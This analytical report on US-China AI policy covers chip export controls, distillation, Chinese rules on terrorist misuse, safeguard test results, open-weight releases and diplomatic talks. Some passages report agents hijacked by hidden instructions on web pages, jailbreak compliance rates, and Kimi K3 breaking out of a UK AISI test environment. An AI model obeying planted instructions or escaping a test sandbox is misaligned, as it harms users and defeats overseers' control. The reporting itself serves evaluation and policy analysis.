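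The export controls have clearly hindered Chinese developers. Engineers in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and one described them as "less than H100", an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. Chinese companies still did most of their frontier model training on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which they accessed through partners abroad. The engineers had an interest in making the controls look futile, so their admissions of weakness are more believable than their claims to be coping.

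Chinese companies have partly made up for weak chips with numbers and good engineering. At the conference, Huawei presented a system that links up to 8,192 of its chips into one large computer. This works for training, but it is expensive and does much less to reduce the cost of answering each user's question, which matters a great deal if Beijing's main aim is to spread AI through the economy. Chinese contacts thought China was about five years from a usable domestic version of extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the smallest chip features. Projections in Congress have China making a chip equal to Nvidia's H200 in 2028, about four years after the original.

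Graylin concluded that the controls were "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly". They do hinder Chinese companies at the frontier, but those companies have adapted to scarcity, so each further restriction achieves less. Their workarounds also last even if Washington changes its rules, which it can do at any time. Supporters of the controls would answer that the policy is meant to hinder Chinese companies, and that a delay of two or three years in chips is very valuable when models improve every few months.

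The steady gap between Chinese and American models doesn't show whether the export controls work, because it could look the same if they had no effect or if they had kept China from catching up. McGuire writes that the controls have materially slowed Chinese AI, and that Chinese companies and leaders repeatedly call them the biggest constraint on it. That is decent evidence that the controls matter, but nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without them.

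### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The Commerce Department had long advised that selling computing power was a service and fell outside export controls, because nobody shipped a product to the customer. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that Chinese companies rented computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere.

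The new rule is meant to close this route. The government's announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives its aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out how it works:

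- Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power, wherever in the world it is.
- The limit also applies across linked data centres, and to chips already installed if their owner later changes how it uses them.
- Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence, which takes them to mid-February 2027.
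- Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems can be exempt.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a requirement for chips sent to the United Arab Emirates, as well as the licences for Southeast Asia and Brazil.

The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By a rough calculation, 750 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take a little over four months to match Epoch AI's estimate of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, and about seven years for GPT-5. A company that stayed under the limit could still train a respectable model, but not one at the frontier.

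It is too early to know whether the rule will work. Suppliers have to find out who ultimately owns a data centre's customers, and those owners can easily hide behind intermediaries. The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to act. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the rule's claims about earlier rentals contestable.

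If the rule survives and officials enforce it, it could slow Chinese frontier training more than any decision about who attends summits, because so much of that training takes place abroad.

### Copying models and banning access

Distillation can save Chinese developers chips and research time. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs only an account and enough money to pay for the answers, not the stronger model's parameters or source code.

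American companies have tried to cut off this access. OpenAI blocked developers in China from its service in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned from China, including those based elsewhere. These were mostly the companies' own decisions. The Biden administration wrote an export control on the parameters of advanced closed models, but no administration enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed it.

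Bans are hard to enforce because a developer can open accounts through intermediaries in other countries. McGuire lists distillation among China's efforts to steal American technology. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the American government's science adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The accusation comes from one side of a technology dispute and is not proof, though companies everywhere have an incentive to copy a better product.

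Distillation might also help explain Kimi K3's weak results on hacking. A distilled model learns best what appears often in the original model's outputs, so there is less to copy if American models refuse to write attacks or their developers withhold the most capable versions from the public. A successful ban would therefore slow Chinese developers most in the areas where they rely on the outputs of American models. It would not stop them, because they could still study published research and American open-weight models, and they have large research teams of their own.

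Copying is also limited because someone else has to go first, so it can narrow the gap with the leader but is a poor way to overtake. A ban on model access is therefore a more plausible way to slow China than diplomatic exclusion, because it at least interferes with something developers use every day.

### Chinese progress while official talks had stopped

The break in official US-China talks on AI is the closest thing to a test of exclusion. The two governments held their first meeting in Geneva in May 2024, and two years later McGuire still described it as the only one. If Chinese developers had needed these talks, their progress should have slowed.

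In May 2024 a Chinese model passed GPT-4 for the first time on Epoch AI's index, 14 months after GPT-4's release. By late 2025 the best Chinese score had risen from about 126 points to 145. In 2026 the gap between Chinese and American models was four to eight months, depending on the measurement. Chinese developers progressed faster than American ones over this period, without official talks to help them.

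This does not prove that the lack of talks had no effect, and it certainly does not prove that their absence helped. The starting point exaggerates the change, because 14 months was the largest gap Epoch AI recorded. If we measure from almost any later date, China appears to have kept pace more than caught up.

Much else changed in those two years. Washington tightened chip controls and then partly loosened them. Developers in both countries learned to train models that reason through a problem before answering, and DeepSeek published its methods for doing so. Any of these changes could have hidden a small effect from the lack of talks.

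China also attended the AI summits in Seoul and Paris, and Chinese and American experts kept meeting unofficially, so it was not really shut out. A single meeting in Geneva is unlikely to have given Chinese developers much to lose. The comparison is evidence against the idea that they depend on official talks, but it would not show a delay of a few weeks.

### The American ban on space cooperation

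People who doubt that exclusion works often point to space. Since 2011, a clause in American spending laws known as the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from using its money to cooperate directly with China without special permission. China was never a partner in the International Space Station, but it launched the first module of its own permanent station, Tiangong, in April 2021 and finished the basic structure in late 2022.

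The case supports part of the argument about AI. Cooperation with NASA would have given China engineering experience and perhaps flights to a working station, far more than a safety summit offers. China reached orbit without that cooperation, so exclusion from a summit is unlikely to slow its AI companies.

Chinese leaders approved a crewed space programme in 1992, with a station as its final stage, almost two decades before the Wolf Amendment. The case therefore does not support the popular claim that the ban drove China to build a station. It is also impossible to tell whether the ban delayed the station, because no one knows how quickly China would have built it if it had worked with NASA.

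The space station analogy fails mainly on supply and speed. China could domestically produce most of what it needed for a space station, and it bought useful technology from Russia in the 1990s. Frontier AI depends on chips that very few companies can make, and no friendly country sells a substitute. Delay also matters more in AI, because a frontier model that arrives five years late is obsolete, while a space station is still useful. Exclusion from talks might therefore matter more in AI than in space if the talks provided anything scarce, but so far they have not.

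Even the American ban left some room for cooperation on safety. In 2021 NASA and the Chinese space agency exchanged data on their spacecraft around Mars to reduce the risk of a collision, which did not require either to share rocket designs.

### The test ban that China refused to join

The 1963 treaty that McGuire cites as a success of American and Soviet diplomacy looks less successful in China's case. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it without China. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any country could join. China refused, calling it a fraud that protected the three powers' nuclear monopoly. On 16 October 1964, 14 months after the signing, China exploded its first atomic bomb. It tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

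An agreement among other countries evidently did not stop China, which was determined to have the bomb. The loss of Soviet help was a more serious obstacle. In the 1950s the Soviet Union had trained Chinese specialists, supplied equipment and promised a sample bomb. It broke that promise in June 1959 and withdrew its advisers the following year. The Chinese named their bomb project 596, after the year and month of the refusal. The withdrawal almost certainly delayed the project, but it also made the Chinese determined to finish the work alone. Chip controls are the closest modern equivalent, and they seem to have had both effects too.

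China chose to stay out of the 1963 test ban treaty because joining would have meant giving up nuclear tests it needed. AI safety talks have so far asked China to give up almost nothing, and it has usually been willing to attend. Its refusal in 1963 is therefore a better guide to how it might respond to a binding limit on AI than to what would happen if it were excluded from talks.

Outsiders have more chances to slow Chinese AI development than they had to slow China's nuclear weapons program, because an AI developer has to keep buying or renting better chips to stay near the frontier. China was close to a working bomb by 1963, and once it had one, it no longer needed foreign help to keep it.

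The treaty was still useful without China. The three signatories moved their tests underground, and radioactive fallout in the air dropped sharply, even though China and France continued to test above ground.

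## Whether China's leaders act to prevent terrorist misuse

China's leaders have good reasons to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and in 2026 they began to act on those reasons. So far they have done more about hacking than about biological weapons, and they still want Chinese developers to publish open-weight models.

### The interest China shares with other countries

An engineered disease released by terrorists anywhere could reach China, and a cyberattack on a bank or a port can spread far beyond its first target. The Communist Party also stakes its authority on keeping order. In March 2014, attackers with knives killed 31 people at Kunming railway station. Within three months, after another attack in Xinjiang, the government began a year-long campaign against terrorism. A government may want cyberweapons for its own forces, but the Party gains nothing if terrorists it cannot control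 also have them.

Experts from both countries have made this argument together. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's CISS have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, and in 2026 four of its members published essays on misuse by non-state actors. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, describes how AI could help small groups do harm that once required an army or a government laboratory. He finds biological weapons particularly worrying and makes three proposals:

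- The two countries would agree on safety guidelines for models, including limits on what they say about cyber, chemical and biological attacks.
- They would share information about people who have tried to misuse models, such as how they behaved and what they probably wanted.
- They would set up emergency lines, so that a group could not start a crisis by making its attack look like another country's work.

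The first of these is meant to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which a malicious user chooses whichever country's model has the weakest safeguards. Such arbitrage makes either country's precautions less effective unless the other takes them too. The last resembles the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026.

Zheng Lefeng, who responded to Chan from the Chinese side, thinks that even an agreement between the two countries would not solve this problem, because the terrorist could turn to a third country. Zheng wants the two countries to agree on "red lines" first and then promote them through the United Nations. This approach is modeled on the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but Zheng admits that that effort relied on controlling rare materials, whereas AI is cheap and easy to copy. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports Chan's proposals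 but doubts that they would be enough. Biological laboratories and computers are much harder to spot than nuclear facilities, and governments have never agreed on how to verify compliance with the treaty that bans biological weapons.

Qi Haotian, another Chinese participant, agrees that preventing such misuse is in China's own interest rather than a favour to a rival, but wants cooperation to address specific dangers, proceed in small steps, and leave room for economic development. The last condition matters most here because Qi opposes "broad limitations on capability diffusion". These terms would probably allow a promise to make models refuse questions about weapons, but not a ban on publishing powerful open-weight models.

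Biosecurity experts have gone into more detail. NTI, an American organisation working on nuclear and biological threats, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association made seven requests to other countries in a joint statement. They asked for protection against misuse of AI tools for biology, and for a requirement that companies making DNA to order screen both orders and customers. They also agreed that nobody should ever create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones.

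Screening would help even if a model's safeguards failed, because a terrorist with good instructions would still need materials. The statement lets each country adapt the requirement to its own laws, and neither organisation can bind its government, but these documents are good evidence that Chinese experts see a shared danger. Neither the essays nor the statement makes American chips a condition for addressing that danger.

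### Why a shared interest may not be enough

A country can fear a danger and still add to it, because it gets the national benefit of releasing a model but suffers only part of the harm. Let *B* be the benefit to China of a release. Let *L* be the expected harm worldwide, meaning the cost of a disaster multiplied by the probability that the release causes it. Let *s* be the share of that harm that would fall on China. The release is then worth *B − sL* to China, while withholding the model is worth zero. Self-interest favours restriction only when

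*sL > B*

If China's gain from releasing the model (*B*) is larger than its own share of the worldwide harm (*sL*) but smaller than the total harm (*L*), China benefits on balance from releasing it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose publishing a model's weights would earn China $2 billion and add a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the world $600 billion. The expected harm is $6 billion. If one-sixth of it fell on China, roughly its share of the world's population, China's expected loss would be $1 billion, less than it would earn, so a selfish government would allow the release. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

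| Invented case | Worldwide harm prevented | China's share of that | Cost to China | Does restriction pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China withholds the model | $6 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | No |
| The same, but half the danger remains because attackers use a foreign model | $3 billion | $0.5 billion | $2 billion | No |
| China withholds a model three times as dangerous | $18 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
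| The developer removes the most dangerous abilities and publishes the rest | $3 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.2 billion | Yes |

The second case is safety arbitrage. If America adopted the same safeguards, China would be back in the first case, where restriction does more good but is still not worthwhile for China. An agreement would also protect China from attackers who use American models, and this could be enough to make signing worthwhile. The last case is the most encouraging, because a government that would never ban a model might still find it easy to make the model safer.

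The benefits of open release are large, though nobody can reliably measure them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how low prices and open weights bring Chinese models more users, whose adaptations improve the models and attract still more users. By March 2026 developers had built over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* also lists as benefits goodwill abroad, customers for Chinese cloud services, and attention that helps start-ups attract investors and staff. Open weights also suit companies that are short of chips, because users run the models on their own computers.

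China would bear a substantial share of the harm in a pandemic, but almost none if a criminal gang used a Chinese model against American hospitals. Beijing can reduce its share without restricting any model by monitoring its own population more closely, which would protect people in China but nobody else.

A company has less incentive than a country to prevent terrorist misuse. Moonshot or Alibaba would suffer almost none of the total harm from a pandemic, so it has little financial reason to hold a model back unless the government, its customers or the law give it one. The same reasoning applies to American companies and the US government. But American developers already keep most of their best models closed, partly to make money from them, so being cautious tends to cost them less.

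The formula leaves out how leaders estimate the danger. If Beijing greatly underestimates the chance of a disaster, it will allow releases that are bad even for China. A speaker on ChinaTalk said that AI safety had risen much higher on the Chinese government's agenda but that officials had not made up their minds about it.

### Official warnings and binding rules

China's official documents have begun to mention misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, though unevenly. Its arms control white paper, published in November 2025, warned about combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. The white paper did not discuss how AI might help people carry out biological or cyber attacks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*, though a paper on arms control would have been an obvious place to do so.

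In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide that warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In response, the framework proposed little beyond assessing more thoroughly how security flaws spread from one model to others. Carnegie found this unsatisfying but thought it significant that the framework acknowledged the risk at all.

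A year later TC260 issued version 3.0 of its framework. *AI Safety in China* reported on it that September (Wagner and Lindblad 2026). Two weeks earlier, it had reported the AI regulator's warning about biological risks, which the white paper left out. But a warning does not require any company to test a model's knowledge of biology before releasing it, and the framework is only guidance.

China's binding rules on AI mostly concern what people in China can see. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to prevent it from producing content that promotes terrorism or extremism. These rules apply to services inside China, so they do little about a model that someone downloads in another country. A later revision of China's cybersecurity law mentioned AI, but *AI Safety in China #23* pointed out that the revision created no new binding duties for developers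 and did not directly address the use of AI in cyberattacks. China has no general AI law. Two groups of Chinese legal scholars have proposed that such a law should cover extreme risks, but it is unclear whether the government will pass one.

The government has also announced broader testing. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, added misuse in dangerous fields to its safety tests. *AI Safety in China #26* reported that the tests CAICT had announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. CAICT also publishes its results without naming the models, so foreign governments cannot use them to tell which models are a concern.

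Beijing can move quickly when a danger threatens its own people. Early in 2026 OpenClaw, an AI agent that operates a user's computer, spread rapidly in China. On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned that some versions were insecure. In March the national cyber emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data, and the Ministry of State Security published a safety guide. The standards committee TC260 drafted instructions for installing and removing the software.

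The formula predicts this, since most of the harm would have fallen on Chinese users and offices. The response to OpenClaw also consisted mainly of advice on using it safely, which put very little burden on the Chinese AI industry. Asking developers to give up foreign users to protect foreigners would burden the industry much more.

### The October 2026 export rules

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed the first rules that directly address the spread of powerful Chinese AI abroad. The rules would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a list that Chinese companies may export only with a licence or not at all. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry justified the AI controls partly by the danger that non-state actors could attack infrastructure, defence industries or government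 systems.

The draft is strict about tools made for attack and lenient about publishing models:

| What a Chinese company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Export highly capable AI for writing and disguising malicious code that could attack sensitive systems | Prohibited |
| Export specified technology for modifying pathogens | Prohibited |
| Install a frontier model on a foreign customer's computers | Licence required |
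| Publish a frontier model's weights | Automatic licence |
| Let foreigners use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not covered by the controls on model exports |
| Export AI technology that is already public | Not covered |

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the controls on frontier models apply to any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. No published Chinese model was known to have reached the training threshold by 20 October, but four had reached the size threshold. Developers could avoid the size threshold by building a slightly smaller model. They could also hurry to publish a large one before the rules take effect, since public technology is exempt.

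None of these thresholds measures whether a model would help a terrorist. A small model trained for biology might be more dangerous than a huge one that writes advertisements. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models as mainly meant to protect Chinese companies' intellectual property, and those on hacking tools as mainly about state security. The list also includes technology for translating languages spoken in China, technology for detecting AI-generated videos, and 12 solar technologies, so preventing terrorism is clearly only one of its several purposes.

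China's draft export controls address some risks of terrorist misuse but leave gaps. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the AI technologies that China would prohibit companies from exporting, which include advanced tools for generating malicious code but nothing specific to biological or chemical weapons. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) describes a ban on exporting pathogen technology, but the ban covers specified laboratory work and does not require chatbots to refuse questions about that work.

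Oddly, publishing a model's weights to the whole world would be easier than sending them to one foreign company. In published answers to journalists, the commerce ministry explained that it wanted to encourage open-source AI and that companies with an automatic licence could generally export as soon as they had reported. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether the automatic licence would amount to more than extra paperwork. It might, because officials would at least know who was publishing what and could tighten the procedure later, but it would not stop dangerous releases as long as officials approved every one.

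Akin's summary of 20 November still described the list as a proposal, but one part had been in force since 16 October, requiring companies to register before selling or licensing the listed technologies abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), citing an account linked to state television, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week. So far, registration has not blocked leading developers.

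### How well Chinese models refuse dangerous requests

Tests show that many Chinese models have had weaker safeguards than the best American ones, though some American models have done badly too. The broadest comparison comes from Concordia AI, whose first monitoring report covered models from 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. It used other researchers' test questions to measure the models' dangerous abilities and safeguards in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

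Most of the models refused too little. The table gives results for American and Chinese models together.

| Test | Models that did well | Models that did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful biology questions, first set | 40% refused more than 80% of them | 35% refused fewer than half |
| Harmful biology questions, second set | 15% refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| Harmful chemistry questions | 30% refused more than 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
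| Resistance to 31 ways of getting round refusals | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |

Only OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models consistently scored above 80 on the last test, and both kept a low risk rating in all four fields. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models' risk ratings for hacking, biology and chemistry rose at first and later fell. Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier in biology. Grok, made by the American company xAI, became much riskier on loss of control, so a model's country doesn't reliably indicate how safe it is.

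The United States government found a larger difference when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. An article on longform.social reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider to divert them from their user's task. Another test, closer to terrorist misuse, combined openly malicious requests with a common technique for getting round refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

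The American government wants customers to choose American AI, so its choice of tests and comparison models deserves some suspicion. But Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing, also found GPT and Claude models among the safest. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a Chinese state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In CAICT's first results for 2026, agents that run on personal devices produced little harmful text but often failed to refuse malicious tasks.

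These figures describe old models, and later results are mixed. Wagner and Lindblad's newsletter lists a May 2026 Concordia AI report that found safeguards against misuse were improving, and an August update in which risk ratings had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Both can be true, because a model that refuses more often may still be more dangerous if it has become much more capable.

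Refusal rates also tell us less about the safety of open-weight models, because tests measure the version the developer published, and a terrorist can alter that version until it stops refusing. Concordia AI found open and closed models about equally safe in most fields, with open models scoring lower only in biology, but this finding holds only for open models that users have not altered.

### Open weights and the move to staged releases

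Open weights weaken two of Chan's three proposals. Users can remove any refusals the two countries agree to train into their models. The countries can also agree to share information about suspicious users, but developers can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. Chinese regulators could therefore have very little to share with American ones, even if they cooperated in good faith.

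Hackers have noticed these advantages. DeepSeek's models are particularly popular with them, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. In October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. A terrorist group could use a published model in the same way, though the article does not call these hackers terrorists.

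China's leaders have known for some time that their support for open models conflicts with their fear of misuse. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 to discuss limiting foreigners' access to the companies' best models. The most restrictive option was to forbid public release. Xi still backed open source in his Shanghai speech nine days after the Reuters report. An analyst on Sinica Podcast's *Trivium China Podcast* said the government was trying to balance competitiveness, cybersecurity and control.

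One way to reduce the conflict is to treat models differently according to how dangerous they are. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may do this. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University have proposed three tiers, based on a model's capability and how easily it can spread. The highest tier would contain models that pose serious threats if malicious actors get them. Liao and Zhang thought that open models did not yet need urgent regulation, but that a jump in ability could quickly change this. They also found that China lacked adequate ways to assess such models or track their spread, and proposed a permanent centre to assess them.

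Developers have started to act before any such system exists. Ding and Anderson describe four recent cases:

- Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the model's weights in August 2026.
- Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November.
- Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.
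- Alibaba presented its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

These steps are the best evidence so far that concern about misuse can change what Chinese companies do. In three of them, as in the last hypothetical case above, the developer gives up some time or a little of the model's value and removes part of the danger. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach the point where they could do real harm. American companies had been restricting their most capable hacking models for months, so the Chinese developers were following an existing practice.

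Their motives are harder to establish. The proposed export ban gave Tencent and Moonshot a reason to remove abilities that might make their models illegal to export. It cannot explain Z.ai's caution in August, though the ministry's meeting in July might. Alibaba may also have kept its weights private to charge for the model, as American companies do. Foreign customers may prefer a supplier that takes security seriously. These precautions make attacks harder whatever the motive, but companies may drop them when the commercial reasons disappear.

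Removing an ability is also more durable than teaching a model to refuse. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving material on cyberattacks out of a model's training makes it harder to misuse, but no method removes the risk completely. Outsiders will need to test whether the new models are weaker at hacking. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, gives some cause for concern because it broke out of a UK AISI test environment, although it did not try to attack other companies' websites.

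The formula implies that China's leaders would act more on biology than on hacking, because a pandemic would certainly hurt China, whereas hackers can aim an attack at someone else. Yet hacking has received most of the attention. One explanation is that the danger is easier to see, since hackers already use Chinese models and no terrorist is known to have made a biological weapon with one. Another is that hacking ability is valuable to the state. Charles Li of the security firm TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards such abilities as "strategic assets". If so, the government would restrict foreign access to them even if it cared nothing about terrorism.

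Beijing's motive matters for predicting what it will do next. A government worried about non-state actors would extend its restrictions on hacking abilities to biology once models became good enough to help with a weapon, while one that wanted to keep hacking abilities for itself would have little reason to. A rule that made Chinese developers test for biological misuse before publishing weights, and hold back any model that failed, would be strong evidence that Beijing is worried about non-state actors. The regulator's warning in September suggests that some officials are thinking about the problem.

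Hacking may still be the easiest issue to agree on. An article in Lawfare argues that neither government will want everyone to have powerful hacking models, and that open-weight models could make them available to everyone within months. The two governments could restrict such models separately, without a treaty and with very little trust. Each would still have to worry that the other was keeping the best versions for its own hackers.

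### Disagreement about who is a terrorist

Beijing and Western governments disagree about who is a terrorist, which is a problem for Chan's proposal to share information about suspects but not for safeguards on models. China's 2015 counter-terrorism law covers advocacy as well as acts, and its list of aims that can make violence or intimidation count as terrorism is open-ended. In Xinjiang, where most of China's Uighurs live, regulations from 2017 treated face veils and "abnormal" beards as signs of extremism. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's campaign there against terrorism and extremism had led to serious human rights violations, possibly including crimes against humanity. It also criticised the vague definitions in the laws behind the campaign. Beijing rejected the findings and says its measures stopped attacks.

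Other governments have already had difficulty relying on China's claims about terrorism. Beijing has long called Dolkun Isa, a Uighur activist who lives in Germany, a terrorist, and it obtained a wanted notice against him through Interpol, which cancelled it in 2018. The United States sanctioned a Uighur militant group, the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, in 2002, when it wanted Chinese support against al-Qaeda. In 2020 it removed the group from one of its terrorist lists, saying there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed, and China objected strongly.

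An American company that detects a suspicious user therefore cannot safely pass on the name just because China asks for information about terrorists. The user might be planning an attack, or might be an exile whose relatives in Xinjiang would suffer. If China sent a list of suspects, American officials would have to work out which of them had done anything violent, and Chinese officials might suspect Washington of protecting violent people. Chan notes that the two countries have cooperated on terrorism and cybercrime before, but only to a limited degree.

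Officials could exchange useful information without identifying anyone. Much of what Chan wants to exchange describes behaviour, such as the kind of attack someone attempted and the pattern of requests that revealed it. Developers can use this to improve their safeguards. Officials would also have to leave out details that would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

When a name is essential, the two governments could agree to share it only for a short list of acts, such as trying to make a biological weapon or disable a power grid. This would fit Qi's condition that cooperation should address specific dangers and leave politics aside. An official who wanted to find a dissident could still invent a plot, so the government receiving the request would have to ask for evidence of the act before identifying anyone, which would be slow in an emergency.

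## What talks with China have produced since 2023

Washington and Beijing have agreed to an emergency line, but by late November 2026 they had not explained how it would work. They have not agreed to the other two measures that Chan proposed against terrorist misuse. Most other results of talks with China since Bletchley are statements of principle or promises to keep talking. None is a treaty, and few contain anything an outsider could check.

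| Meeting | Who took part | Result | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers, including China's, and AI companies | China did not sign the ministers' statement; one Chinese company signed safety commitments | Yes, for the companies |
| Geneva, May 2024 | American and Chinese officials | No joint statement | Nothing to check |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
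| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China but not the United States or Britain | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 signatories, including China and the United States | Declaration mostly about AI's benefits | No |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Plan for an official dialogue on AI | Only whether it meets |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | The dialogue again, and a channel for AI incidents | Partly, once the channel exists |
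| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | By the American account, humans must be involved in military decisions | No |

### The summits after Bletchley

China took no part in the leaders' session at Seoul but attended the ministers' meeting the next day. There, 27 countries and the European Union promised to work out common thresholds for severe risk, such as the point at which a model could really help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. China did not sign. Few texts from these summits were as specific, so its refusal supports the critics who thought Beijing would accept only vague promises. But the others signed anyway, so China's presence did not weaken the text. The signatories then failed to follow up, and the Paris summit ended without agreed thresholds.

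The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, while China, represented by a vice premier, signed it. Britain complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The organisers had already dropped "safety" from the summit's name, and a text about inclusive and sustainable AI suited Beijing's emphasis on development. A year later, in New Delhi, both China and the United States endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary measures. Whether a country signs one of these documents is therefore weak evidence of whether it takes dangerous AI seriously.

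### Geneva and Lima

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, then at the National Security Council and now at Anthropic, led the American side with the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side.

McGuire remembers American technical experts facing Chinese diplomats. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes generalists from diplomatic and security offices on both sides, without the agencies that could test an AI model. The two accounts are broadly consistent, since an official who specialises in technology policy knows more about AI than a regional diplomat but may never have evaluated a model.

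The Geneva talks did not have a second round. Asia Society blames the change of administration in Washington, and says the talks did not survive it because no agency with technical knowledge and authority over frontier models had a stake in them.

Six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter, credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement. The talks may have helped, but the promise required no change in American policy, which had called for keeping a human in the loop since at least 2022.

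The Lima statement is not legally binding and does not define human control. A president who approves a strike within two minutes on a computer's recommendation has arguably kept control. Neither country will let the other inspect its nuclear command system to check how much it relies on AI.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has suggested making the promise more useful by having the two countries agree on operational rules for assessing and controlling the risks, with red lines that both accept. He prefers this to a total ban on AI in nuclear command, which he thinks is unrealistic. He would also bring in other nuclear powers, such as Russia, France and Britain. Trump and Xi had an opportunity for this in Shenzhen, where they also met Vladimir Putin. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), the three men agreed only to keep discussing how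 to reduce nuclear risks.

### Beijing and Washington

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an official AI dialogue. Treasury Secretary Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's most important achievements. He said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. Washington had not issued a matching statement when Asia Society published its analysis.

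Anthropic's Mythos model probably did more to change Beijing's mind than American diplomacy did. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that China at first treated Mythos as hype or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Chinese officials then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecom networks and other infrastructure exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to agree on practices for preventing misuse and handling a crisis. It also gives Beijing a reason to ask for access to the tools, which Washington is unlikely to grant.

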